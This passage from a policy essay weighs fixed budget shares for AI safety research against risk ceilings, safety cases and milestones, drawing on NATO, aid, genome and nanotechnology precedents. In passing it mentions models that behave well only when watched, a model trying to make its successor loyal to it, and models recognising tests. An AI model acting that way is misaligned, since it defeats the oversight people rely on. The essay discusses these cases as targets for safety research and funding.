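Supporters of a target can reasonably reply that a field's capacity isn't fixed. Funders who wait for capacity to appear before they spend will wait a long time. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than the same money in two years. One of its examples is Epoch, which is roughly tripling its capacity on a three-year grant of $68 million. Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start new organisations through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety projects, which suggests it doesn't see the current number of organisations as a limit.

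Researchers can also switch fields. At the three main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from about 1 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to about 8 percent in 2026. Only about one in six of the 2026 papers had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, so most of the growth came from people outside the 1,100. A language model sorted these papers by title and abstract, and some are probably ordinary machine-learning papers whose abstracts mention safety. Even so, clearly far more people could do safety work for a public grant than now do it full time.

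Supervision is harder to expand. The Coefficient Giving recruiter says the foundation often hires grantmakers straight from university but can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Research teams have the same problem. Fellowships are on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in safety research in 2026, about twice the staff of the entire field a year earlier, and the organisations that might employ them lack senior people to guide them. Because supervisors are the scarcest input, a government that wanted to ease the shortage would fund professorships and senior posts before more doctoral students, even though ministers can more easily announce large numbers of studentships.

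The safety field can absorb money for compute sooner than money for staff. A university team that can afford experiments only on small models can use ten times the compute within months if it has access to larger models. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger compute budgets. AI agents like those Anthropic tested could help the field absorb more by turning compute into research without new staff, at least where someone has already built a good test. A rise in compute spending is also easier to reverse than a rise in hiring. But a government in a hurry will favour whatever research uses the most compute over mathematical work or the study of institutions, which use very little.

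A government could also phase in a target, as the AI Futures Project proposed for companies' compute. The NIH's experience suggests that the end of the phase-in needs as much planning as the beginning. The government could slow its increases well before reaching the target and tell universities years ahead what funding to expect afterward.

Counting commitments instead of yearly spending would have a similar effect. If the government signs 333 units of ten-year grants in its first year, it pays out about 33 units that year. Added to the existing 20, that brings safety spending to about 53 units, which researchers could plausibly use. If it signs the same amount every year, payments on the new grants rise by about 33 units a year and reach 333 in the tenth. The government could then say from the start that it devotes one third of its AI budget to safety, though for several years it would spend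 far less than that. Campaigners would need to know whether the stated share referred to commitments or yearly spending.

### China and Washington

How well a field can use new money also depends on where it is spent. In China, independent safety work is limited mainly by a lack of funding. According to an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, independent Chinese AI safety "has basically no money". The author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on safety full time, but there were no jobs beyond a few posts and an underfunded doctoral track.

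Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. The article cites research showing that many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80 to 90 percent of their money abroad to raising 80 to 90 percent of it at home in the years that followed. Chinese donors gave about $21 billion to charity in 2023, mostly to established causes such as health and education, compared with $557 billion given in the United States.

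China's largest safety institutions are government bodies or have government backing, and they also do other work. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier-safety research, but it also builds its own family of language models. China's counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute began in 2025 as a network of people employed elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. A Chinese ratio target would therefore probably raise safety spending in places that could use it, because China has the researchers but lacks posts for them. But most of the money would go to institutions that also do capability work, where it is easiest to relabel that work as safety, and independent groups might receive none of it.

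Many employees of AI companies will become rich when their employers go public, and some will want to spend the money on AI policy. Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that American safety advocacy is too small and too uniform to use that money well. Only a handful of groups have experienced political staff, so donors will either put too much into those few or hold back.

Leicht's main example is a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and funded the federal body that tests AI models, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups opposed it because of the override, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks other politicians will conclude that proposing a compromise on safety is dangerous. If donors give much more money to the same few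 groups, he expects more conflicts like this and a backlash against the whole subject. He wants donors to first fund new organisations with different politics and tactics.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and a single bill that he says was never going to pass is weak evidence for a general claim. His concern is also about campaign money, which provokes opponents in a way that a grant for interpretability research does not. A public ratio target would fund research and testing, not advertisements. His point about narrowness still applies, though. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, its largest safety grant. That may be an excellent choice, but a government that had to spend quickly would also be drawn to a few large recipients, and the success of its spending would then depend on their being right.

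According to the Coefficient Giving post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, some of it as investment. If even part of that arrives, governments that raise their safety budgets at the same time will compete with the philanthropists for a few hundred experienced people, and much of both sums will go into those people's salaries. A government could do more by paying for things that private donors can't easily provide, such as permanent university posts, time on public supercomputers, and its own staff to test models.

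## Quality and direction of research against the amount spent

Two governments can spend the same amount on safety and get very different results. The share of spending that goes to safety doesn't show which problems researchers studied or how well they studied them.

Two governments could each spend 1,000 units a year on AI research, including 100 on safety, and both would report a share of 10 percent. The first might spend its 100 units on filters to stop a chatbot, which its tax office bought from a software company, from leaking taxpayers' records. The second might fund research on how to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being watched, and on what can go wrong when thousands of AI agents from different companies interact. No customer will pay a company to solve either of these research problems.

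Whether the second programme is better depends on how much of the work would have happened anyway and how much of it succeeds. Suppose the software company would have paid for 80 of the 100 units of filter work itself, because a chatbot that leaks tax records is hard to sell, and that nine tenths of the work succeeds. The first government has then added 18 units of useful work. Nobody else would have funded the second programme's 100 units, so if a fifth of its research succeeds, it adds 20. If only a tenth does, it adds 10 and the filters were the better purchase, though the safety share is 10 percent in every case.

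### What companies study and what they leave

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They sorted the 80 relevant papers into 11 research areas.

Of the 80 papers, 69 fell into four areas: 31 were on better use of human feedback, which includes RLHF, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 on safety evaluations. Only one was about deliberately building small misaligned models to study them. None were about the safety of interactions between AI systems, or about control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

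Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how research in each area would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. RLHF helps with all of these. They identified three areas that would probably progress slowly without outside funding. The first is research on deliberately misaligned models, which could invite regulation and might later be used in court as proof that the company knew of a danger. The second is research on harmful interactions between different companies' systems, where it is hard to say who is at fault. The third is "safety by design", the search for kinds of AI that are fundamentally safer than today's neural networks, which takes years and does little for current products. The British government had already committed £59 million to one version of safety by design, more than twice the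 total for the Alignment Project.

The count is more than two years old and incomplete. The search missed some DeepMind work on interacting systems, and companies may keep robustness work private to avoid helping attackers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a later count covering more institutions, used a language model to help sort 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It found 1,178 on safety and reliability, which made up at least 15 percent of the companies' papers and at most 13 percent of the universities'. By share alone, the companies did better. But they concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation and persuasion.

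Strauss and colleagues mostly blame commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publishing evidence that its product harms people. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure for universities was only 6 percent and they have no product to protect. The paper also blames outsiders' lack of access to records of how people use the models. A government that wanted this research would have to arrange access to those records as well as pay for grants.

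The mix of topics in safety research has also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideas such as agency and intelligence, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. The 2020 percentages probably rest on a few dozen papers (19 of 34 is 55.9 percent, and 6 of 34 is 17.6), so they are imprecise. Even so, a funder that tracked only safety's share of all papers would have missed this change.

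### What researchers would fund

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 did, each for areas they knew. They scored importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored tractability the same way, by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's overall score is the product of its two averages, with a maximum of 25.

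Forecasting which abilities models will gain as they grow came first with 21.25. Tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22. The table compares four of the areas in the company count with the closest areas in the survey.

| Research area | Company papers, out of 80 | Place in the experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 12th and 13th |
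| Safety evaluations | 9 | Six of the top ten |
| Control | 0 | 15th |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 7th, 8th and 11th |

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have come third. Respondents also rated their own fields, which they may favour. One respondent worried that research on the top area would help advance capabilities.

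At $10 million each, the 15 highest-ranked areas would cost $150 million over two years, while Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That supports the critics, since a modest sum could pay for the best-rated work. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask what a second $10 million in each area would achieve. They also list eight areas, mostly in security, that respondents considered important but too hard to tackle with $10 million, such as protecting a model's files from theft. Controlling who can access a model scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. They recommend larger AI security programmes lasting two to five years, so the amount spent matters a great deal in that field.

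In AI control, a small, well-directed research budget seems to have influenced much larger organisations. Redwood Research developed the idea with money from philanthropists while the three companies had published nothing that Delaney and colleagues would classify as control research. By 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed the idea, though endorsement is a weaker commitment than funding.

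A government should therefore be more reluctant to fund work like RLHF than research on interacting systems or deliberately misaligned models. But it shouldn't rule out everything that companies already do. Companies publish a lot of research on safety evaluations, for example, but they have an incentive to design tests that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues conclude that governments and philanthropists should fund this work however much companies spend on it.

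### Whether funders can pick the best projects

Critics of spending targets often add that a few projects produce most of the value, so funders should look for those projects instead of spending more. Value does seem to be concentrated this way in other fields. The economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff reported in 2000 that the top tenth of inventions in the data sets they studied earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, and the expert survey can't be used to estimate it. Its scores stop at 25 and the 15th area scored 17, so they couldn't show that one area is worth a hundred times as much as another.

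If a few projects produce most of the value, the effect of a larger budget depends on whether funders can recognise those projects in advance. Suppose there are 100 projects of equal cost, of which five are worth 100 each and the other 95 are worth 1 each. A funder who can spot the five and backs ten projects gets 505 of the possible 595, and doubling the budget adds only 10. A funder who chooses at random gets an average of 59.5 from ten projects, and doubling the budget doubles that to 119. The random funder misses all five of the best projects 58 percent of the time with ten choices and 13 percent of the time with 33.

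Real funders fall somewhere between these two. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and reported in 2015 that those with better review scores tended to have more citations and patents. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data a year later and found that, among the best-scoring fifth of applications, scores poorly predicted which projects would be most productive. Reviewers can apparently reject weak proposals but struggle to tell the outstanding ones from the good. Delaney and colleagues think success in safety research is also hard to predict, and that funders should often back projects that will probably fail but would matter a lot if they worked.

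This makes volume matter again, provided the extra projects are as promising as the first ones, which may not hold if safety spending has to grow seventeenfold in a few years. Direction still matters, because neglected areas are easier to choose than winning projects. A funder who can't tell which of 50 projects on interacting systems will succeed can still see that companies have little reason to pay for any of them.

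### A ceiling on risk

Many critics would prefer rules that address danger directly. The AI Futures Project, which also proposed a minimum share of compute for published safety research, thinks the ideal rule would be a ceiling on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, weighting each assessor the same way for every company, and require each company to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

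In the takeoff scenario that Gan borrowed, the group estimates that the ceiling could bring the risk down from 75 percent to around 40. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month for 18 months do give a total of about 42 percent. But if the ceiling stretched the takeoff to 30 months and each company used its full allowance, the total would be about 60 percent. To keep the total risk from rising, a monthly limit would have to get stricter as the takeoff got longer. The group admits that 1 percent is enormous compared with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

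It gives two reasons for ranking a constant compute share below a well-run ceiling. First, when companies may use only a fixed percentage of their compute for capability research, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with safety research. Second, slowing down is often the wrong remedy. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company should withdraw the model until it has a fix. A share rule gives the company no reason to do that, but under a ceiling its assessed risk would stay high until it did. A ceiling also rewards companies for choosing safer but more expensive designs and for paying to monitor their own systems.

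The AI Futures Project acknowledges the ceiling's weaknesses. The ceiling depends on competent assessors, whom companies will press for low estimates. METR, a non-profit that already reviews frontier developers, gave no numerical estimate of risk in the report the group cites. A government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it dislikes. Assessors who look only at the near future may miss indirect effects, such as a rival stealing a more advanced model. The ceiling also gives companies little reason to do long-term alignment research, the kind of work the second government in the example funds.

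The ceiling also can't remove the uncertainty about what safety research achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains that a fixed division of compute fixes the dates of new models and lets risk vary, while a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. In his scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's guesses, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows if nobody learned anything more about safety. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving with all of the developer's compute. If a rival would overtake the developer after 30 months, no rule can keep both the ceiling and that deadline unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed.

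Even at that minimum productivity, safety research leaves no compute for building the model. Gan's workable plan has the developer do only safety research at first and catch up later, when its total compute has grown and catching up takes a smaller share of it. The plan requires safety research to be up to 21 percent more productive than the minimum. At that level, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

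### Safety cases, milestones and danger thresholds

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator could require one before a company trains or releases a model. For example, a company might claim that its model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company would have to show that training had removed the relevant knowledge, that testers couldn't restore it, and that filters catch whatever remains. If reviewers found a flaw in any step the argument depended on, the company would have to delay the release.

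A rule requiring safety cases can steer research without a spending target. Delaney and colleagues think evidence that a company has removed dangerous knowledge from a model could be persuasive in a safety case, and only two of the 80 company papers were on how to remove it. A company that needed this evidence would have a reason to fund the research. But a safety case covers one system, so the rule gives companies much less reason to study how different companies' systems interact. Tests that find nothing are also weak evidence if the model may be able to recognise that it is being tested.

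Funders can also name the result they want. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends offering prizes for technology that lets outsiders verify how AI companies use their computers, and building a data centre that outsiders can fully check. Anyone could see whether the data centre was finished. The think tank also asks for at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a dollar amount rather than a share. Milestones work less well when nobody can write a good test in advance. A government could offer a prize for detecting 95 percent of the deceptive behaviours that testers plant in a model, but deception that arises naturally may be harder to find.

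The Institute for Progress would not set a share of company spending in advance. Analysts would first decide which kinds of AI-run AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the risky work to safety research, society's defences, serving customers or developing new applications. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on this approach, since those who expect no danger also expect the rule never to take effect. But a company could move all of those resources to serving customers and spend no more on safety.

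The bigger problem is that if a government waits for the threshold before it pays for safety research, the results may come too late. In Gan's scenario a developer needs 17 months of compute even if it does nothing else, and a university needs several years to train a researcher. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, propose starting now on transparency, verification and the government's own expertise. They aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, which is partly why they prefer measures that would be useful anyway.

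### Why the amount still matters

Supporters of a safety share can answer that most of these alternatives require someone to judge the risk, and that judgments differ so much that the choice of assessors could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 percent. The average is 1.9 percent, so the company exceeds a 1 percent ceiling. If the third assessor were replaced by one who said 1 percent, the average would be 0.5 percent and the company would pass.

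Spending figures are contested too. In the invented budget with defence reliability work and public compute, the share was anywhere from 1 to 9 percent, depending on the definitions. But once a government has published its definitions, accountants can apply them to every company or ministry in the same way, while no definition can settle whether the risk is 0.1 or 5 percent. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that its proposed compute rule would apply to every company equally, and that investigators could more easily prove that an official took a bribe to ignore a violation than that a risk estimate was biased. The group would introduce compute shares before the ceiling, even though it considers the ceiling better.

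The alternatives also do little for a public research budget. A ministry that funds universities has no dangerous models, so a ceiling or a safety case requirement wouldn't apply to it. Those rules apply to companies, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the ceiling is weak at encouraging long-term research. The work that companies have least reason to do needs public or philanthropic money, and a government that has budgeted 5 units for safety can't direct 100 units to that work.

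A ministry could publish its safety spending by research area next to an estimate of how much work companies do in each. The first government would then have to list its spending on filters under an area where companies already do most of the work. However, applicants would soon learn to describe their projects as work in neglected areas. Three people sorted the 80 company papers, and a ministry could probably repeat the exercise every year for less than one average Alignment Project grant.

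## Fixed spending shares in other policy fields

Governments have reserved fixed shares of spending for decades, so applicants have long reworded ordinary projects to fit funders' categories. Two such shares, one for genetically engineered crops and one for the human genome, funded research on a technology's risks or social effects within the programme that promoted it. Campaigners wanted the same for nanotechnology, but Congress never fixed a share. NATO's defence target and the United Nations' aid target, both shares of national income, have little to do with research on risk, but they have the longest record of campaigners and governments arguing over a single number.

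### Genetically engineered crops

The US farm law of 1990 required the Department of Agriculture to set aside 1 percent of its biotechnology research spending to study the technology's risks. Congress raised the figure to 2 percent in 2002. The current law does not explain the number, but it gives priority to research on limiting the risks of engineered animals, plants and microbes, tracking their spread, studying how their genes pass to wild relatives, and comparing them with other ways of farming. The department must consult its own regulators about what to fund, since one purpose of the research is to help them develop long-term policy.

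The department would struggle to meet this share by relabelling existing research, because it must award the money as grants under this section of the law. An official couldn't, for example, count an old soil study as risk assessment.

The total is easier to manipulate, because the 2 percent applies to research on biotechnology "as defined and determined by the Secretary" of Agriculture. Suppose the department spends 200 units on engineering crops and 150 on breeding ordinary crops with the help of genetic tests. If the Secretary counts both as biotechnology, risk research gets 7 units. If only the engineering counts, it gets 4. Both definitions comply with the law, and a Secretary who would rather spend the money on new crops has a reason to choose the narrow one.

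The 2 percent floor moved some money, but not much. The grant programme has usually had a few million dollars a year. If it gets $4 million, the department is counting at most $200 million as biotechnology research. That $4 million funds about ten grants of $400,000 a year to cover all the engineered plants, animals and microbes in the country.

Nobody seems to have published a thorough evaluation of what those grants changed, but one episode suggests the limits of a small fixed share. In 1999 the Cornell entomologist John Losey and colleagues reported that pollen from maize engineered to kill insects also killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Farmers had been growing the maize since 1996. After the report, the department and an industry group jointly paid for field studies, which found in 2001 that the risk to monarchs was negligible. A modest project aimed at one question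 settled it in about two years, after nine years in which the fixed share had not.

### The human genome

In 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, announced that part of the US genome budget should go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research. The NIH began with about 3 percent and later moved to about 5 percent, while the Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, set aside about 3 percent. In 1993 Congress required the NIH genome centre to spend at least 5 percent. Watson seems to have picked the initial figure without calculating what ELSI research would cost.

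The share worked well as a way to direct money to ELSI research. NIH spending on ELSI rose from under $2 million in 1990 to well over $10 million a year by the end of the project in 2003, because the genome budget grew and the share grew with it. Relabelling was probably a small problem, since the money went through a separate programme with its own reviewers. But many kinds of work counted towards the share, including studies of how people react to genetic test results, research on insurance and employment, and philosophy and history with no immediate use in policy.

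Some of the research was useful in practice. The programme paid for trials of carrier testing for cystic fibrosis, which tells couples whether they could have a child with the disease, and an NIH panel drew on such work in 1997 when it advised doctors on whom to offer the test. A task force on genetic information and health insurance reported in 1993, and in 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. It is hard to say how much the research contributed to that law. Its sponsors had been introducing versions of it since 1995, but opposition in Congress delayed it, and more research would not have removed that opposition.

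A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no process for turning its findings into policy. Erik Fisher, who studied the programme in 2005 to draw lessons for nanotechnology, similarly argued that it had produced a large literature but had little means of affecting policy or the science itself. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who had chaired the programme's advisory group, wrote in 1999 that Watson had told colleagues he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. If she reported him accurately and he was serious, the fixed share was partly meant to keep critics busy.

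Whether the safety share is 5 percent or 33 percent, a government could likewise fund hundreds of good papers on AI safety without giving the researchers any way to change how anyone builds or uses a model.

### Nanotechnology

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on materials and devices a few billionths of a metre across. Particles this small can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't, so research that could improve batteries and drugs also raised concerns about health and the environment. In 2005 the campaign group Environmental Defense asked for at least $100 million a year for research on these risks, about a tenth of the programme's budget at the time. Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group, told Congress in 2008 that at least 10 percent of the budget should go to such research.

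The initiative said it was already spending $37.7 million of its roughly $1.3 billion on environmental, health and safety research in 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 22 of 119 projects were not primarily about risk, and excluding them cut the total by about a fifth. Maynard's group applied a stricter test, counting only projects that were highly relevant to risk, and was left with about $13 million.

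| Who counted risk research in 2006 | Amount | Share of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| The initiative itself | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| Government Accountability Office | About $30 million | 2.3% |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | About $13 million | 1.0% |

Many of the projects that the auditors rejected used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. They were about safety in a sense, but they did not study the risks of nanotechnology itself. AI spending could be misclassified in the same way. A transport ministry could plausibly count a model that finds cracks in bridges as AI safety because it makes people safer, even though the project does not examine whether AI systems are dangerous.

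The auditors blamed a reporting system that gave agencies no guidance on how to divide a project with several purposes, and they didn't accuse anyone of cheating. Relabelling of this kind can happen without bad intent when a form allows only one category per project and the official filling it in knows which one looks better.

Congress never wrote the 10 percent share into law, but reported spending on risk still rose to around $100 million by 2012. The programme's total budget had grown to about $1.9 billion by then, so the share was a little over 5 percent. The campaigners of 2005 had reached their dollar target, before adjusting for inflation, but only about half of their percentage target. They had treated the two targets as the same request, but the two were equivalent only if the total budget stayed constant.

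Hearings, audits and a critical 2008 review by the National Research Council probably all contributed to the rise. Some of the rise may also have been relabelling, and nobody seems to have repeated the strict count for later years to check. If only a third of the 2012 money was highly relevant, as in 2006, the true share was under 2 percent.

Risk research was meant to identify the dangers of nanotechnology before products spread, but it did this poorly. Maynard's group kept a list of consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanotechnology. The list grew from 212 products in March 2006 to over 1,000 in August 2009, while reported spending on risk research only about doubled. No disaster followed, but that can't be credited to the research, since it lagged behind the market.

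### Two percent for defence

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. *The Politics of 2 Percent* (Techau 2015) looked for a reason why the figure should be 2 percent rather than 3 or 1.5 and found no convincing one. A NATO official said that 2 percent would, almost by coincidence, pay for all the military capabilities the alliance knew it lacked.

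Techau's main complaint is that NATO's defence spending target measures input, not whether an army can deploy, how long it can fight or whether its government would send it. A country's share also rises if its economy shrinks while its spending stays the same. He nonetheless called the target indispensable, because it turns a complicated quarrel over who protects Europe into a number that anyone can check. Washington had come to use it to divide allies into partners and free riders.

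In 2011 NATO developed better measures, based on output, such as how many forces a member can deploy and sustain. It has used them every year since, but the results are secret. Techau found that members tolerate public shaming over the crude spending figure but resist it over the detailed measures, because those reveal more. A safety ministry might meet the same resistance, and the measure that spenders agree to publish may be the one that embarrasses them least.

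What counts toward the 2 percent is defined more clearly than what counts toward any of the risk shares. NATO (2026) publishes a definition that has allowed consistent comparisons since 1963. It includes soldiers' pensions and research that leads to no weapon, but excludes civil defence. Police forces count only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad. Where an activity is partly civilian, such as an airfield, only the military part counts, and only if its cost can be separated out or estimated. An AI budget could apply the same rule to projects that combine safety and capability work.

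Whether the target raised spending depends on the period, and in the first eight years it did not. Techau reports that British defence spending had fallen by 9 percent since 2008 and Italy's by 21 percent. In 2014, NATO's European members and Canada together spent 1.4 percent of GDP on defence. That year Russia annexed Crimea, and the heads of government repeated the 2 percent target at a summit in Wales and set a date of 2024 for it.

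According to NATO's annual report, spending by Europe and Canada has risen 106 percent in real terms since 2014. Their combined share was 2.3 percent in 2025, by NATO's figures. If the share had stayed at 1.4 percent, they would have spent closer to $350 billion that year than the actual total of about $571 billion. In March 2026 NATO announced that all members had reported reaching the target, an outcome Techau had thought highly unrealistic.

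By July, figures based on actual spending contradicted the announcement, showing three members below 2 percent in 2025. Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) puts Albania at 1.48 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and the Czech Republic at 1.86. Before the summit that month, NATO had reportedly asked the same three to resubmit parts of their data, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

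Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026) reports Prime Minister Andrej Babiš's statement that his country declared defence spending of 2.01 percent of GDP for 2025 and NATO recognised only 1.85. Babiš has an obvious interest in blaming his predecessor, who insists that the country met the target, but NATO's published figure is close to the one Babiš gave. On his numbers, NATO rejected about 8 percent of the spending the Czechs claimed. In the nanotechnology count, the auditors disallowed a fifth and the stricter reviewers about two thirds. A definition that everyone has used for decades and a body that checks the returns seem to limit how much countries overstate their spending.

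Governments can use the rules on what counts as defence spending to their advantage. In 2015 the British government relabelled parts of its budget as defence to stay above NATO's target of 2 percent of GDP. This helped it meet the target without adding any soldiers. A parliamentary committee concluded the next year that the additions, which included war pensions, were within NATO's rules.

### The higher target of 2025

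At The Hague in 2025, NATO's members raised their defence spending target to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. Of this, 3.5 percentage points are for core defence under the old definition. The other 1.5 are for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure, defending networks and strengthening the arms industry.

The two parts have different origins. The Brussels research centre CSDS (2025) notes that meeting the military targets would in any case have pushed most members toward 3 or 3.5 percent. It calls the extra 1.5 percent "a creative accounting exercise" that let President Trump claim the symbolic figure of 5. The Atlantic Council's *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* points out that the summit declaration did not define what counts toward the 1.5 percent, included no reporting standards, and set the first progress check for 2029.

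A former NATO adviser told The Washington Times (2025) that Italy had at first wanted to count a planned bridge to Sicily toward the 1.5 percent target, and the American ambassador to NATO objected to counting bridges without strategic military value. According to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an overview by an Estonian think tank, NATO's official figures don't include progress toward the target. Estonia's prime minister says that his country has already met it, but outsiders have little to check his claim against.

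The same alliance, with many of the same finance ministries, has therefore had one spending target with an agreed definition and one without. Relabelling had a marginal effect on the first, but may become the main way members comply with the second.

Spending also doesn't turn quickly into military strength. In 2015 an analyst quoted by Techau warned that Germany couldn't absorb a doubling of its budget from €37 billion to €74 billion without waste. Germany is still expected to spend 2.69 percent of its income this year and plans more than €200 billion by 2030. But ICDS lists the cancellations of a German frigate project and a joint European combat aircraft programme among recent setbacks. Nobody yet knows how much capability the money will buy, and the 2 percent target doesn't measure that.

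### The threat or the target

Techau thought that visible threats, not pledges, would persuade voters to spend more on defence, and what has happened since mostly supports him. The increases vary with geography, whereas they should be spread fairly evenly across the members that signed the target if it were the main cause. NATO expects Lithuania to spend 5.33 percent of GDP this year, Estonia 5.11, Latvia 4.92 and Poland 4.68, and all four border Russia or its ally Belarus. The Star's *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that Germany and mostly Nordic and eastern countries are finding the money while Britain, France and Italy struggle.

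But the target has left a trace of its own. ICDS counts 12 members that only just cleared 2 percent in 2025. Belgium should spend 2 percent this year, and Portugal and Italy 2.1. Fear of Russia alone would not bring countries as different as these to almost the same figure, so governments that felt less threatened were probably aiming at the number. Belgium makes a good example, because in 2015 its defence minister expected spending to fall to around 0.5 percent by 2019. (Some of the bunching may come from choices about what to report.)

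The United States also used the share to press its allies. American presidents had asked Europe to spend more for decades, and Trump could threaten particular allies over a published figure. The share seems to have been less a cause of higher spending than a guide to how much to spend in response to threats from Moscow or Washington.

### Aid and the 0.7 percent target

Of the five targets, the aid target has the best-documented origin and the most embarrassing one. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, traced it to a 1958 statement by the World Council of Churches, which asked for at least 1 percent of rich countries' national income. The council left no record of how it chose the figure. Clemens and Moss think it was a round number, about double the flow of money to poor countries in the mid-1950s. *That One Per Cent Aid Target* (2006) traces the idea to President Kennedy's economic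 advisers in 1961, while noting earlier roots.

The 1 percent target covered private investment as well as aid. The OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* explains that governments can't control or predict private flows, and can't adjust their own spending to make up for them. So officials worked out a target for aid alone. A commission led by the former Canadian prime minister Lester Pearson set the number at 0.7 percent in 1969. One of its staff told Clemens and Moss that 0.6 percent seemed too modest, because countries such as France had reached 0.72 percent by 1968. The staff member said they then debated 0.70 against 0.75 and chose 0.70 because it was simpler.

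A national target for AI safety's share of spending would have a similar flaw if it counted both public and company spending, because the share would depend partly on decisions that ministers don't make. If companies doubled their capability spending, the government could miss its target without having changed anything.

Economists had supplied what looked like a scientific basis for the 1 percent. They asked how much investment poor countries needed to grow at a chosen rate and subtracted what those countries saved. As a share of rich countries' income, the need is

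need = (poor countries' income / rich countries' income) × (k · g − s),

where k is the capital needed to produce one dollar of yearly output, g is the growth rate wanted and s is the share of income that poor countries save. With the figures for all developing countries in 1963, a k of 3.5 and growth of 6 percent, Clemens and Moss get 1.07 percent, very near the churches' figure. Official aid made up about three quarters of the flows, which gives a need for aid of 0.8 percent.

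The result depends heavily on k, which economists of the time set at 3 or 4. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the need from 0.07 percent to 2.06 percent, about thirty times as much. The model's apparent 1 percent result was in the middle of a range wide enough to support almost any policy.

By 2003 poor countries saved more and rich countries were much richer, so the same method put the aid need of the poorest countries at 0.01 percent of rich countries' income and gave a negative number for developing countries as a whole. Clemens and Moss don't recommend giving 0.01 percent. They argue that the model was never credible, and that anyone who believed in it would have changed the target as conditions changed. The target stayed at 0.7 percent because the number was familiar.

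They also dispute the common belief that rich countries promised to reach the target. The UN resolution of 1970 said that each country would "exert its best efforts", and later declarations used similar wording. The OECD describes the target as first agreed in 1970 and repeatedly re-endorsed. This is true of the number, but it is easy to misread as a promise to pay.

### Whether aid rose

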